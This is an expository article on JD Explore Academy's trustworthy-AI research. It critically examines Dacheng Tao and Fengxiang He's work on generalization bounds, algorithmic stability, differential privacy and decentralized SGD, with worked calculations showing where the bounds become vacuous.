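# JD Explore Academy's theory of trustworthy AI: generalization, stability and adversarial robustness

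## The research programme and its case for theory

JD Explore Academy is a research unit of JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers. Its first president was the machine-learning researcher Dacheng Tao, and one of its groups worked on "trustworthy AI", the attempt to build systems that people have good reason to rely on. Tao, Fengxiang He and their co-authors proved theorems about deep neural networks, the large layered models behind modern image recognition and language software. The theorems concern how well a trained network performs on data outside its training set, how much it depends on any single training example, and what drawbacks come with making it resist deliberate attack. Tao and He also made the broader claim that theory of this kind is a foundation for trustworthy AI.

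### The Academy and its people

Bowen Zhou, then chairman of JD's technology committee, announced the Academy at a company conference in November 2020. The plan covered six sectors, including data science, quantum computing, and "ethics and science", according to Yang (2021), in *In-Depth Report*, an article on JD's corporate blog. By September 2021 the Academy described a narrower focus on three research areas: quantum machine learning, trustworthy AI and "super deep learning" (the Academy's own label), according to 图与推荐's *直播* (2021), a Chinese notice for an online lecture by Tao.

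Fengxiang He led the trustworthy AI group. JD Explore Academy's advert for a post in Beijing, *Research Scientist*, listed four lines of work for the group: deep learning theory and explainability, privacy preservation in machine learning, AI ethics, and "AI + X", meaning the application of AI in other fields. Theory was listed first, and the hiring requirements fitted that order. Applicants needed at least two papers as leading author at top conferences or journals, plus either strong programming or a strong mathematical background, "preferably" with competition medals. A separate group of JD researchers around Zhou wrote *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a guide for practitioners published in ACM Computing Surveys.

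Much of the theory predates the group, so it is fairer to describe the research programme as one that began at the University of Sydney and continued at JD. The selected papers on Fengxiang He's web page start in 2019, and He took a doctorate at Sydney, where Tao also worked. *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (He and Tao, 2020), the fullest statement of their outlook, lists a Sydney affiliation and does not mention JD.

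Both men have since left JD. Tao is now a Distinguished University Professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whose *Meet Our People* page lists his JD posts in the past tense. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN's speaker profile, *Tao Dacheng*, still includes deep learning theory and trustworthy AI among his recent interests. Fengxiang He was a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh as of January 2025, according to a web page that also lists deep learning theory and decentralized learning (training across many machines without a central one) among his topics.

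It is unclear whether anyone at the Academy still does this kind of theory. GMT8 Press' *JD CEO Xu Ran* (2025) reported that JD's chief executive, Xu Ran, said in September 2025 that the company's founder, Liu Qiangdong, had personally become director of the "JD Research Institute", which is probably the Academy under another English name. Two months later JD and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology opened a joint laboratory, with the Academy as one of the responsible partners. According to GMT8 Press' *JD and Hong Kong University of Science and Technology establish joint laboratory* (2025), the laboratory studies intelligent supply chains and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines. JD's AI announcements during 2026 have likewise been about robots, logistics and shopping assistants, though a small theory group could still exist.

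### The white paper and Tao's four criteria

The Academy's best-known statement on trustworthy AI is a policy document, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Academy published it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the publication date as 9 July 2021 in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*. In the preface, the two organisations call the stability, explainability and fairness of AI the core issues for everyone concerned. They recommend wider use of federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data, and of differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can change the trained model. They also want more legislation,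 commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

The white paper had some influence, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, still cites it as part of the groundwork. But in practice the white paper emphasizes testing much more than proof. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) identified testing and evaluation as one of the document's most promising mechanisms, and noted that CAICT had already opened an evaluation programme to Chinese AI companies that April.

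In July 2021 Tao spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and named four criteria for reliable AI. Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of CAICT slides, gives them one line each:

- Stability is the ability of an AI system to resist malicious attacks.
- Explainability (the slides have "interpretability") means that humans can understand the system's decisions.
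- Privacy protection means that the system does not divulge private information about individuals or groups.
- Fairness means that the system treats all users fairly.

Tao said the "first and foremost task" was to find ways to quantify algorithms, models and systems on all four criteria, the *China Daily* journalist He Wei (2021) reported in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*. Mathematics can then be applied, since a theorem has to be about a quantity. Yet the quantity that Tao and He studied most, the difference between performance in training and performance afterwards, is not one of the four criteria. Connecting it to trustworthiness therefore requires an argument, and some terms have to be defined first.

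### The basic quantities

Suppose engineers want a network that recognises road signs in photographs. They collect a training set $S$ of $N$ photographs, each with the correct label. For any photograph, they can score the network's answer with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

The empirical risk is the network's average loss on the training photographs. The expected risk is its average loss over the whole distribution from which the photographs come, that is, over every photograph the camera might deliver, with likelier ones counting for more. In the notation of He and Tao, for a trained network $h$, a loss $l$, training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and a random new example $Z$:

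$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(h) = \frac{l(h, z_1) + \dots + l(h, z_N)}{N}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,l(h, Z)\,].$$

The generalization gap is $\mathcal{R}(h) - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(h)$. If the network misreads 1% of its training photographs and would misread 6% of all photographs, the gap is 5 percentage points. A network that had memorised its training set could have an empirical risk of zero and a large gap. Experimenters can't compute the expected risk exactly, because they don't have all the photographs, so they estimate it on a test set of photographs not used in training.

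Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often many millions of them) to lower the empirical risk. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters and draws a small random batch of training examples. It calculates the gradient of the batch's average loss, which is the direction in parameter space along which that loss rises fastest, and takes a short step the opposite way. It repeats this with new batches, usually many thousands of times. Because the batches are random, two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

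An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained network fail. The change can be so small that a person would not notice it, or would notice it and not care.

### Two meanings of "stability"

Tao's first criterion is stability, a term learning theorists already used in a different sense. In Tao's sense, a car's neural network lacks stability if a few strips of tape on a stop sign make it classify the sign as a speed limit. Here an attacker has changed the network's input after training, while the network itself stays fixed.

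Now leave the street alone and go back to the training set. Take out one of, say, 50,000 photographs, put a different one in its place, and train again. If the second network has almost the same loss as the first on any photograph one cares to try, and if this holds whichever training photograph one swaps, then the training algorithm is stable in the learning theorists' sense. No attacker need be involved, and no sign has been touched. (With a randomised method such as SGD the comparison is between averages over the random draws.)

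Neither stability nor adversarial robustness implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same fixed network is perfectly stable when training photographs are swapped, but tape on a sign may still fool that network. Another algorithm could look only at the first training photograph and return a network that gives that photograph's label to every sign. Tape would never change this network's answer, but swapping that one photograph can change the label given to every sign.

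Resistance to altered inputs is usually called adversarial robustness, and insensitivity to a single training example is called algorithmic stability. The distinction matters in reading the group's work because a theorem about algorithmic stability is not evidence on Tao's first criterion, even when the wording suggests that it is. If anything, such a theorem bears on the third criterion, because differential privacy is a strict kind of algorithmic stability.

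### The argument for theory

He and Tao do not set out their case in numbered steps. Still, the introduction to their survey and the abstract of Tao's lecture of 12 September 2021 contain one, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety-critical uses of deep learning need assurance about cases that were not in the training data.
2. Proved upper limits on the generalization gap, known as generalization bounds, can give that assurance.
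3. Researchers can make such bounds informative for the networks that people really use.

He and Tao argue most warmly for the need for assurance. They write that deep learning relies heavily on experiments "without solid theoretical foundations". Practitioners find that a trick works, suggest an intuition for why, and often leave the intuition unchecked. He and Tao think this weakens people's ability to identify, manage and prevent disasters caused by algorithms, and damages confidence in fields such as autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Training data cannot cover every future circumstance, and He and Tao worry especially about "long-tail" events, the many kinds of situation that are individually rare but collectively keep occurring, and that can be fatal.

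Why should a bound help? A typical one has this shape: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of the training set,

$$\mathcal{R}(h) \le \hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(h) + B,$$

where $B$ depends on the number of examples, on $\delta$, and on some measure of the network or of the algorithm that trained it. Everything on the right-hand side is, at least in principle, something an engineer can calculate. The left-hand side is the thing the engineer wants to know and cannot observe. If $B$ is small, good results in training carry over to unseen data, and this is a matter of proof.

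A bound on expected risk gives limited assurance because expected risk is an average. Suppose a sign half covered in snow appears once in 100,000 photographs and the network always misreads it. That failure adds 0.00001 to the expected risk, so a proof that the expected risk is below 1% would leave room for about a thousand separate failures of this size. These are the long-tail events that He and Tao invoke. Their definitions also assume that training examples and future examples come independently from the same distribution. "Unseen" therefore means new photographs from the same source, which excludes a car that moves to a country with different signs or an attacker who puts tape on a sign.

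Testing is also a serious alternative to theory. If a network is tested on 10,000 photographs that played no part in training, a standard result in probability (Hoeffding's inequality) puts its true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. This requires the same assumption about the source of the data, but no deep learning theory or knowledge of how the network works. A generalization bound could add an explanation of which features of the network, the data or the training method make the generalization gap small, and so what an engineer should change to shrink it. He and Tao have this use in mind too when they complain that missing theory holds back the design of new algorithms as well as confidence in existing ones.

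Tao and He acknowledged that these bounds may not be informative about real networks. Classical bounds grow with the size of the model, and deep networks are so large that $B$ can exceed the largest possible loss. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no useful limit on the error. In the lecture abstract that 图与推荐 posted, Tao recalled that deep networks can memorise training data even when the labels are random, and said there was "still no clear explanation" of why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalize at all. The capacity measures researchers had proposed usually depended on network size and failed for very large models.

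In 2020 and 2021, Tao and He had a plan for reaching informative bounds. They placed much of their hope in SGD. A large network can represent a vast range of functions, but SGD may find only a small fraction of them, and a bound that counted only those functions could be much smaller. They write that one can "expect" such an improvement, but it is a conjecture.

Even a good bound on the generalization gap would not by itself show that a system meets Tao's four criteria. He and Tao report that two of them, privacy preservation and adversarial robustness, are closely related to generalization. They say that an algorithm that generalizes well usually protects privacy well, but they are less specific about robustness. They claim no comparable relationship for fairness. The Academy's group listed explainability and deep learning theory as a single line of work, although the two have different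 aims. A theorem may explain why networks in general perform well on new data, whereas Tao's criterion requires that a person can understand why a particular network made a particular decision, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

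## Generalization: what the bounds say about unseen data

The case for theory made by He and Tao depends on generalization bounds small enough to be useful, but they say almost every tool available in 2020 gave vacuous bounds. Members of the group tried to improve on these in three papers. Two of the papers come from the University of Sydney and the third lists Sydney, Edinburgh and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, but none lists JD as an affiliation.

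### Memorizing random labels

He and Tao begin the recent history of the problem in 2017, when Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on pictures with random labels, so that a frog might be labeled "truck". The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly. Random labels hold no information about new pictures, so a network trained on them can do no better than chance outside its training set. The same network trained on correct labels does very well on new pictures. The training error is close to zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

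Classical theory measures how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. When there are only two labels, a family "shatters" a set of photographs if, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in the family gets every label right. The family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) in every possible way, but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

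For a family with VC dimension $V$ and $N$ training examples, the survey gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every classifier $h$ in the family:

$$\mathcal{R}(h) \le \hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(eN/V)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A network that can fit any labels on 50,000 training examples has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. At exactly 50,000, the first square root is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the bound is vacuous because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The second square root adds only about 0.005 for $\delta = 0.05$. To reduce the first square root to 0.1 with the same data, the VC dimension would have to be about 30. But a network's VC dimension grows with its size, and the tightest estimate in the survey is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of computing units. A summary table near the end of the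 survey appears to invert these VC rates, which would give larger networks smaller bounds, so the theorem is the version to use.

The bound is large because it covers every classifier in the family at once, including those that have memorized noise, whose generalization gap is very large. The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* still describes classical parameter counting as "often vacuous for modern deep networks".

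Theorists have therefore looked for measures other than size. One line of work replaces the parameter count with the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each layer can stretch its input. He and Tao trace its progress from bounds that double with every extra layer to bounds with no explicit dependence on depth. They also warn that the norms may grow with the network, in which case the bounds would still depend indirectly on its size.

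### Shortcut connections

He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Why ResNet Works?*, used weight norms to study ResNets. In a plain network, each layer passes its output only to the next. A ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in later. Shortcuts make very deep networks much easier to train. They also make the network more complicated, which on the classical view should widen the generalization gap, but practitioners had not seen this happen.

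The paper measures complexity by the covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every function the network can compute to lie close to one of them. He et al. call the plain chain of layers the "stem" and the shortcuts "vines". They prove that the whole network's covering number is at most a product with one factor for each weight matrix, and that a factor has the same form on a vine as on the stem. Most shortcuts contain no weights and just copy their input (13 of the 16 in the 34-layer ResNet). Such a shortcut can compute only one function, so its factor is 1.

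For the 34-layer network, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\lambda + \frac{8}{N^{3/2}} + \frac{36\sqrt{R}\,\ln N}{N} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\lambda$ is a training error that also penalises answers that are right by less than a margin $\lambda$, and $R$ combines the norms of the data and of all the weight matrices. He and colleagues conclude that shortcuts lower the training error without worsening generalization. They also conclude that engineers should keep the weights small, which supports weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights during training.

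The proof does not fully support the first conclusion. He and colleagues concede that a vine may change the factors belonging to the stem, and they leave this as an open problem. Their formula shows the effect. If every layer has norm 1, each of the 16 shortcuts doubles a quantity inside $R$ that would otherwise stay the same, multiplying it by 65,536 in total. With 50,000 examples, the term containing $R$ stays below 1 only while $R$ is below about 16,500. Other factors in $R$ might be small enough to compensate, but He and colleagues do not calculate the bound for a trained network or report any experiments of their own. Two networks with the same upper bound on the gap can also have very different gaps.

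### Batch size and learning rate

He, Liu and Tao shifted their focus from the network to how SGD trains it in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well* (NeurIPS 2019). The batch size $b$ is the number of examples in each random batch, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. They advise against letting the ratio $b/\eta$ get too large.

The theorem is of the PAC-Bayes type. The theorist fixes a "prior" distribution over the parameters before seeing any data. Training with random batches produces another distribution, and the bound grows with the distance between the two. To find out where SGD ends up, He and colleagues assume that the gradients of single examples scatter around the true gradient in a Gaussian bell curve with a fixed covariance matrix $C$, and that the loss near its minimum is a smooth bowl with curvature matrix $A$. Batch size and learning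 rate stay constant. SGD then settles into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum and, with one further symmetry assumption, the bound on the generalization gap for a network with $d$ parameters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{\eta}{2b}\operatorname{tr}(CA^{-1}) + d\ln\frac{2b}{\eta} - \ln\det(CA^{-1}) - d + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln N + 4}{4N-2}}.$$

Two terms contain the ratio $b/\eta$. As the ratio rises, the first term falls and the second rises, and the rise is larger than the fall if $d$ is larger than $\frac{\eta}{2b}\operatorname{tr}(CA^{-1})$. He and colleagues assume $d$ is that large because networks have so many parameters.

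The experiment behind the advice used 1,600 networks. Two architectures were each trained on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with every combination of 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 and 20 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20. Training error was almost zero throughout, so test accuracy could stand in for the generalization gap. In the four combinations of architecture and dataset, the rank correlation between test accuracy and the ratio of batch size to learning rate, $b/\eta$, lay between −0.94 and −0.98, where −1 would mean a perfectly inverse order. One weakness is that each network's score was its best test accuracy over 200 passes through the data, so the test set was also used to choose the stopping point.

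He and colleagues never calculate a value for the bound, but their experiment and assumption imply a minimum. Between the smallest ratio in the experiment ($16/0.20 = 80$) and the largest ($320/0.01 = 32{,}000$), the second term rises by $d\ln 400$, about $6d$, and under their assumption the first can fall by at most $d$. Since the numerator can't be negative at the smallest ratio, it must be at least about $5d$ at the largest. With 50,000 examples, the bound there exceeds 1 for any network with more than about 40,000 parameters, and is at least 5 for a network with a million. A large $d$ makes the bound move in the right direction, but it also makes the bound vacuous, at least at the high end of the range.

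The practical advice rests on the experiments with 1,600 networks, and the theorem may explain the pattern they show. The NeurIPS referees for *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well* (2019) had doubts about both. One questioned the Gaussian assumption and pointed out that raising the learning rate must eventually stop helping. The published tables include such a case, in which higher learning rates went with lower accuracy for the VGG-19 architecture on CIFAR-100 with batches of 16. Another referee wanted more varied models and noted that the experiments switched off momentum, a standard addition to SGD. The meta-reviewer accepted that the result was distinctive but warned that the pattern "could be totally different" for more complex models.

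### How much the decision boundary moves

When two training runs on the same data produce different classifiers, their decision boundaries, the sets of inputs where a classifier is tied between two labels, won't quite coincide. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, measured the mismatch by the probability $AV$ that two training runs disagree about a random input. Whenever two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement implies frequent error. They prove that the expected risk, averaged over runs, is at least

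$$1-\sqrt{1-AV}.$$

If the runs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average error rate is at least 5.1%.

This is a lower bound on error, but assurance requires an upper bound. If all the runs make the same mistakes, $AV$ is zero and the theorem allows any error rate. Disagreement did track accuracy in the experiments, though. Lei and colleagues trained three architectures in three ways, ten times each, and estimated disagreement on 100,000 artificial images per dataset. Settings with less disagreement had higher test accuracy. In a further trial with 50 networks of various widths and depths, the rank correlation between the two had an absolute value above 0.9. (The text there calls it positive, but the abstract and the rest of the paper call it negative, as the argument requires.) Since the method compares only predictions, an engineer can use it to choose between models without labelled test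 data.

For an upper bound, Lei and colleagues ask how much of the training set was really necessary. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of it (no longer the learning rate) is enough to train a second network that disagrees with the first on only a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected risk is at most

$$\Omega + \sqrt{4\Omega\Delta} + 8\Delta + \epsilon,$$

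where $\Omega = \epsilon + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2(1-\eta)N)}$ and $\Delta = \eta\ln(e/\eta) + \ln(2/\delta)/N$. The proof also assumes that the examples left out are easy ones: the second network's most common answer on them is right, and the two networks disagree on them no more than they do elsewhere. Lei and colleagues call this mild, but it assumes a good part of what one would like to prove.

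The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is a real advance on VC dimension, but its conditions are still hard to meet. The term $8\Delta$ alone exceeds 1 unless $\eta$ is below about 0.027, or 1,350 of 50,000 images, and a network trained on only those images would have to agree almost everywhere with one trained on all 50,000. The paper plots $\epsilon$ against $\eta$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but doesn't calculate the bound in its main text.

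### Are such bounds too loose to explain anything?

Arguably, none of these bounds explains deep learning. Where a bound is vacuous, the small generalization gap must have another explanation. A bound whose value is far too high may still rank training methods correctly, as the batch-size result seems to, but the ranking is then an empirical finding that an engineer could have obtained from the experiment without the theorem.

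Informative bounds now exist, even for language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the best recent example in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, they proved minimum accuracies on new tasks of the same kind. These minimums were only 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before this training.

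Their method counts the bits needed to write down what the extra training changed. If that takes $C$ bits, the penalty is roughly $\sqrt{C\ln 2/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of training questions. With their 456,285 mathematics questions, a change of 5,000 bits would give a penalty of about 0.06, or 6 percentage points of accuracy. Writing out 4 billion new parameters at 16 bits each would give a penalty of about 220, far above the maximum possible accuracy of 1. So Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" without restrictions, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

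Guarantees for whole language models are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Random guessing would score 15.62, so the bound is barely informative. It guarantees only that the model predicts text at least as well as guessing among 29,000 equally likely tokens, while the model's measured loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to guessing among about 165. The bound was vacuous with a smaller calibration sample.

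*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that earlier informative bounds applied to randomised, compressed or coarsely rounded networks, such as a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 2 bits per parameter, and might not hold for the originals. Zhu and colleagues' bound likewise applies to the student and might not hold for the original Qwen model. It also takes the original model as given, so it doesn't explain why training on vast amounts of text worked. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) comes closer to an explanation. It studies language models whose size grows in proportion to their training data, and its bound depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much performance is lost by rounding the parameters. Both shrink as models grow, which would explain why larger models generalize better.

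He and Tao were therefore right that informative bounds for large networks were possible, and that one should measure something smaller than the whole family of functions. They hoped that the behaviour of SGD would supply the measure, but Zhu and colleagues' theorem depends only on the final model and how briefly one can describe it, not on the training procedure.

### Future data from somewhere else

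All these theorems assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but safety arguments often depend on conditions that have changed since the engineers collected their data. This objection is more serious than the looseness of the bounds, because a tighter bound wouldn't remove it.

A small change in the data can raise the average error by only a limited amount. Suppose a proof shows that a network's expected risk is at most 1%, and that later 3% of its photographs come from a new source. Its overall error rate is then at most 0.97% plus 3%, or just under 4%. This guarantee is sound, but the network could still fail on every photograph from the new source. If those are the snow-covered signs, the engineer still doesn't know how well the network classifies them.

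Another option is to collect labelled examples from the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues include a theorem for this case, in which the penalty for the size of the change disappears and only a statistical error remains. That error is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence. But this amounts to an ordinary test, and it requires someone to have anticipated the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues state that without such data, their bounds fail when the distribution shifts.

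An informative bound can show that a network has not merely memorized its training set, but in a safety case it shouldn't count as evidence of how the network will behave under rare or changed conditions.

### The 2025 textbook

Springer published He and Tao's later textbook, *Foundations of Deep Learning*, in 2025. The book's description on Schweitzer Online keeps most of the survey's framing. Generalization is still described as a "cloud" over the classical theory, excess parameters are still said to make "almost all existing tools vacuous", and the gap in understanding is still said to undermine confidence in autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. The remark about existing tools needed more qualification in 2025 than in 2020, because others had found informative bounds for compressed language models.

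The description differs only modestly from the survey. The survey named three routes to an explanation: complexity measures that don't depend on size, the behaviour of SGD, and the benefits of excess parameters. The description presents the first two as the major paths and the third as a related discovery. It lists privacy and adversarial robustness among the ethical and security concerns but omits fairness, which had its own part in the survey. It also completes a sentence that the survey left unfinished, saying that more robust algorithms "might have a worse generalizability".

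## Algorithmic stability: how much one training example matters

A highly stable algorithm has a small generalization gap, so a theorist can bound the gap without measuring the trained network or the family it came from. He, Tao and their co-authors published a paper on the link with differential privacy in 2021 and one on training across many machines in 2022. Other theorists have since challenged the 2022 paper.

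### Why a stable algorithm generalizes

Let $A(S)$ be the network that an algorithm $A$ trains on a set $S$ of $N$ examples, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same set with example $z_i$ replaced by a new one, $z_i'$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\gamma$ if, for every training set, every replacement and every test example $z$,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\,l(A(S),z)-\mathbb{E}\,l(A(S^{(i)}),z)\,\right|\le\gamma,$$

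where the averages are over the algorithm's own random draws. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the idea in 2002.

The proof that stability limits the generalization gap takes a few lines. The network $A(S)$ has never seen $z_i'$, so its average loss on $z_i'$ is its expected risk. Both examples come from the same distribution, so exchanging their names changes no average, and the expected risk is also the average loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i$. Averaged over training sets, therefore,

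$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{R}(A(S))-\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(A(S))\right]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\left[l(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-l(A(S),z_i)\right]\le\gamma.$$

Each term on the right compares the loss on $z_i$ of a network trained without $z_i$ and a network trained with it. If training on an example barely lowers the loss on that example, the network hasn't memorized it.

This argument doesn't involve the number of parameters, which is a clear advantage over VC-type bounds. But random labels are a problem here too. If a network that can fit any labels is trained on random ones, then retrained after the label of one picture is changed, it gives the new label, and its loss on the old label jumps from 0 to 1. Uniform stability has to hold for every training set, including this one, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous even for a network trained on correct labels. Researchers studying deep networks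 therefore often average over training sets instead of taking the worst case.

The result above also holds only on average. For a single training set, *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound of order $\gamma\ln N\ln(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$. This bound applies to losses up to $M$ and fails with probability at most $\delta$. Even a perfectly stable algorithm keeps the $1/\sqrt N$ term, because a finite training set can always be unrepresentative.

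### From privacy to generalization

Differential privacy asks for more than similar losses. An algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and for any set $B$ of possible trained models,

$$P[A(S)\in B]\le e^{\epsilon}\,P[A(S')\in B]+\delta.$$

(This $\delta$ is part of the privacy guarantee, not the failure probability of a generalization bound.) If the examples are patients' records, then at $\epsilon=0.1$ adding or changing one patient's record can make any outcome of training at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\epsilon=3$ it can make an outcome about 20 times as likely, and someone who inspects the model might learn a good deal about whether that record was in the training data.

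To get from privacy to stability, rearrange the definition so that it limits the difference between the two probabilities:

$$P[A(S)\in B]-P[A(S')\in B]\le 1-e^{-\epsilon}+\delta e^{-\epsilon}.$$

Now let $B$ be the set of models whose loss on some example $z$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the expected loss is the integral of this probability as $t$ runs from 0 to $M$. Replacing one training example therefore changes the expected loss by at most

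$$M(1-e^{-\epsilon})+M\delta e^{-\epsilon}.$$

So a differentially private algorithm is uniformly stable, and this quantity limits its average generalization gap.

He, Wang and Tao (2021) developed the link in *Tighter generalization bounds for iterative differentially private learning algorithms*, published at the UAI conference. They had posted a first version in July 2020, some months before JD announced the Academy. They also proved that, for a single training run with enough data, the gap is very probably below $9\epsilon$ when the loss lies between 0 and 1. Nissim and Stemmer had earlier proved a limit of $13\epsilon$. With $\delta$ close to 0, the limits compare as follows.

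| $\epsilon$ | Average gap: $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ | Single run: $9\epsilon$ | Earlier limit: $13\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 27 | 39 |

The guarantee is informative only for small $\epsilon$. The single-run bound becomes vacuous at about $\epsilon=0.11$, compared with about 0.077 for the earlier bound, which still leaves most of the range uncovered. A smaller limit requires a lower $\epsilon$, because adding data alone doesn't help. At $\epsilon=1$, the average limit is 0.63 whether there are a thousand examples or a billion.

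Training consists of many steps, and each step that uses the data reveals a little more about them. The paper's composition theorem works out the total. If each of $T$ steps is private at level $\epsilon_0$, simple addition gives $T\epsilon_0$ for the whole run. But the amounts revealed at different steps partly cancel, and the total is in fact no more than

$$\epsilon'=\epsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}+T\epsilon_0\,\frac{e^{\epsilon_0}-1}{e^{\epsilon_0}+1},$$

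at the price of a small extra failure probability $\tilde\delta$, which the analyst chooses. For 1,000 steps at $\epsilon_0=0.001$ and $\tilde\delta=10^{-5}$, the total is about 0.15 instead of 1. The limit on the average gap falls from 0.63 to 0.14, although $9\epsilon'$ is still about 1.4. Earlier composition theorems already had this $\epsilon'$; He, Wang and Tao tightened the $\delta$ that goes with it. Members of the group later used the same tools to put a privacy level on adversarial training.

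The theorem shows that a privacy guarantee implies generalization. The converse does not hold in general, although He and Tao write in their survey that it usually does. For example, an algorithm could train an excellent network and then copy one patient's record into an unused part of the model file. The network's predictions and generalization gap would stay the same, but the patient would have no privacy left. An engineer therefore can't treat a small generalization gap as evidence of privacy.

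### Training on a network of machines

Hospitals that may not pool their records can still train a model together. In decentralized SGD, each of $m$ machines keeps its own $n$ examples, so that $N=mn$, and its own copy of the parameters. At each step, machine $k$ averages its parameters $w_k$ with those of its neighbours and subtracts a gradient calculated from its own data:

$$w_k^{(t+1)}=\sum_{l=1}^m P_{kl}\,w_l^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla l\left(w_k^{(t)};z_k^{(t)}\right).$$

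The number $P_{kl}$ is the weight that machine $k$ gives to machine $l$, and it is zero if they have no link. Every row and column of $P$ sums to 1.

How fast averaging brings the machines' models together depends on the spectral gap of $P$, $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $P$ other than the leading eigenvalue, 1. Without new gradients, each round of averaging would multiply the differences between the models by at most $\lambda$. If every machine averages all the models with equal weight, $\lambda$ is 0 and one round makes them identical. On a ring of 64 machines, where each gives a third of the weight to itself and to each neighbour, $\lambda$ is about 0.997, and the slowest-shrinking pattern of differences takes about 215 rounds to halve.

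Does the shape of the network affect generalization? Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD*, argued that it does. This is Academy work in the full sense. He and Tao give JD Explore Academy as their only affiliation, and the lead author, Tongtian Zhu, was an intern there. They measured stability by the squared distance between the parameters of two training runs whose data differ in one example, averaged over the examples and the machines. They proved a bound on it of order

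$$\frac1N+\frac1m+\lambda^2.$$

A further lemma turns this into a bound on the generalization gap of the consensus model, the average of all the machines' copies.

The terms $1/m$ and $\lambda^2$ don't shrink as the data grow. With unlimited data on the ring of 64 machines, they still add up to about 1.01, before multiplication by constants that the paper leaves unspecified. But for a fixed number of steps, the true effect of one example vanishes as $n$ grows. If each machine draws one example per step for $T$ steps, the probability is at least $1-T/n$ that the machine holding the replaced example never draws it, in which case the two runs are identical, whatever the network.

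Part of this may come from an assumption in the theorem. Zhu and colleagues assume that the differences between the two runs' weights follow a Gaussian distribution. To support this, they trained thirty ResNet-18 models on handwritten digits with 16 machines and found a roughly bell-shaped histogram of differences in the last layer. But the theorem also needs the mean of the Gaussian to be large enough. Its conditions imply that the squared length of the mean is at least $1/m$, so they assume an instability of $1/m$ from the start. With more data, one example should move the weights less, which makes this condition harder to meet.

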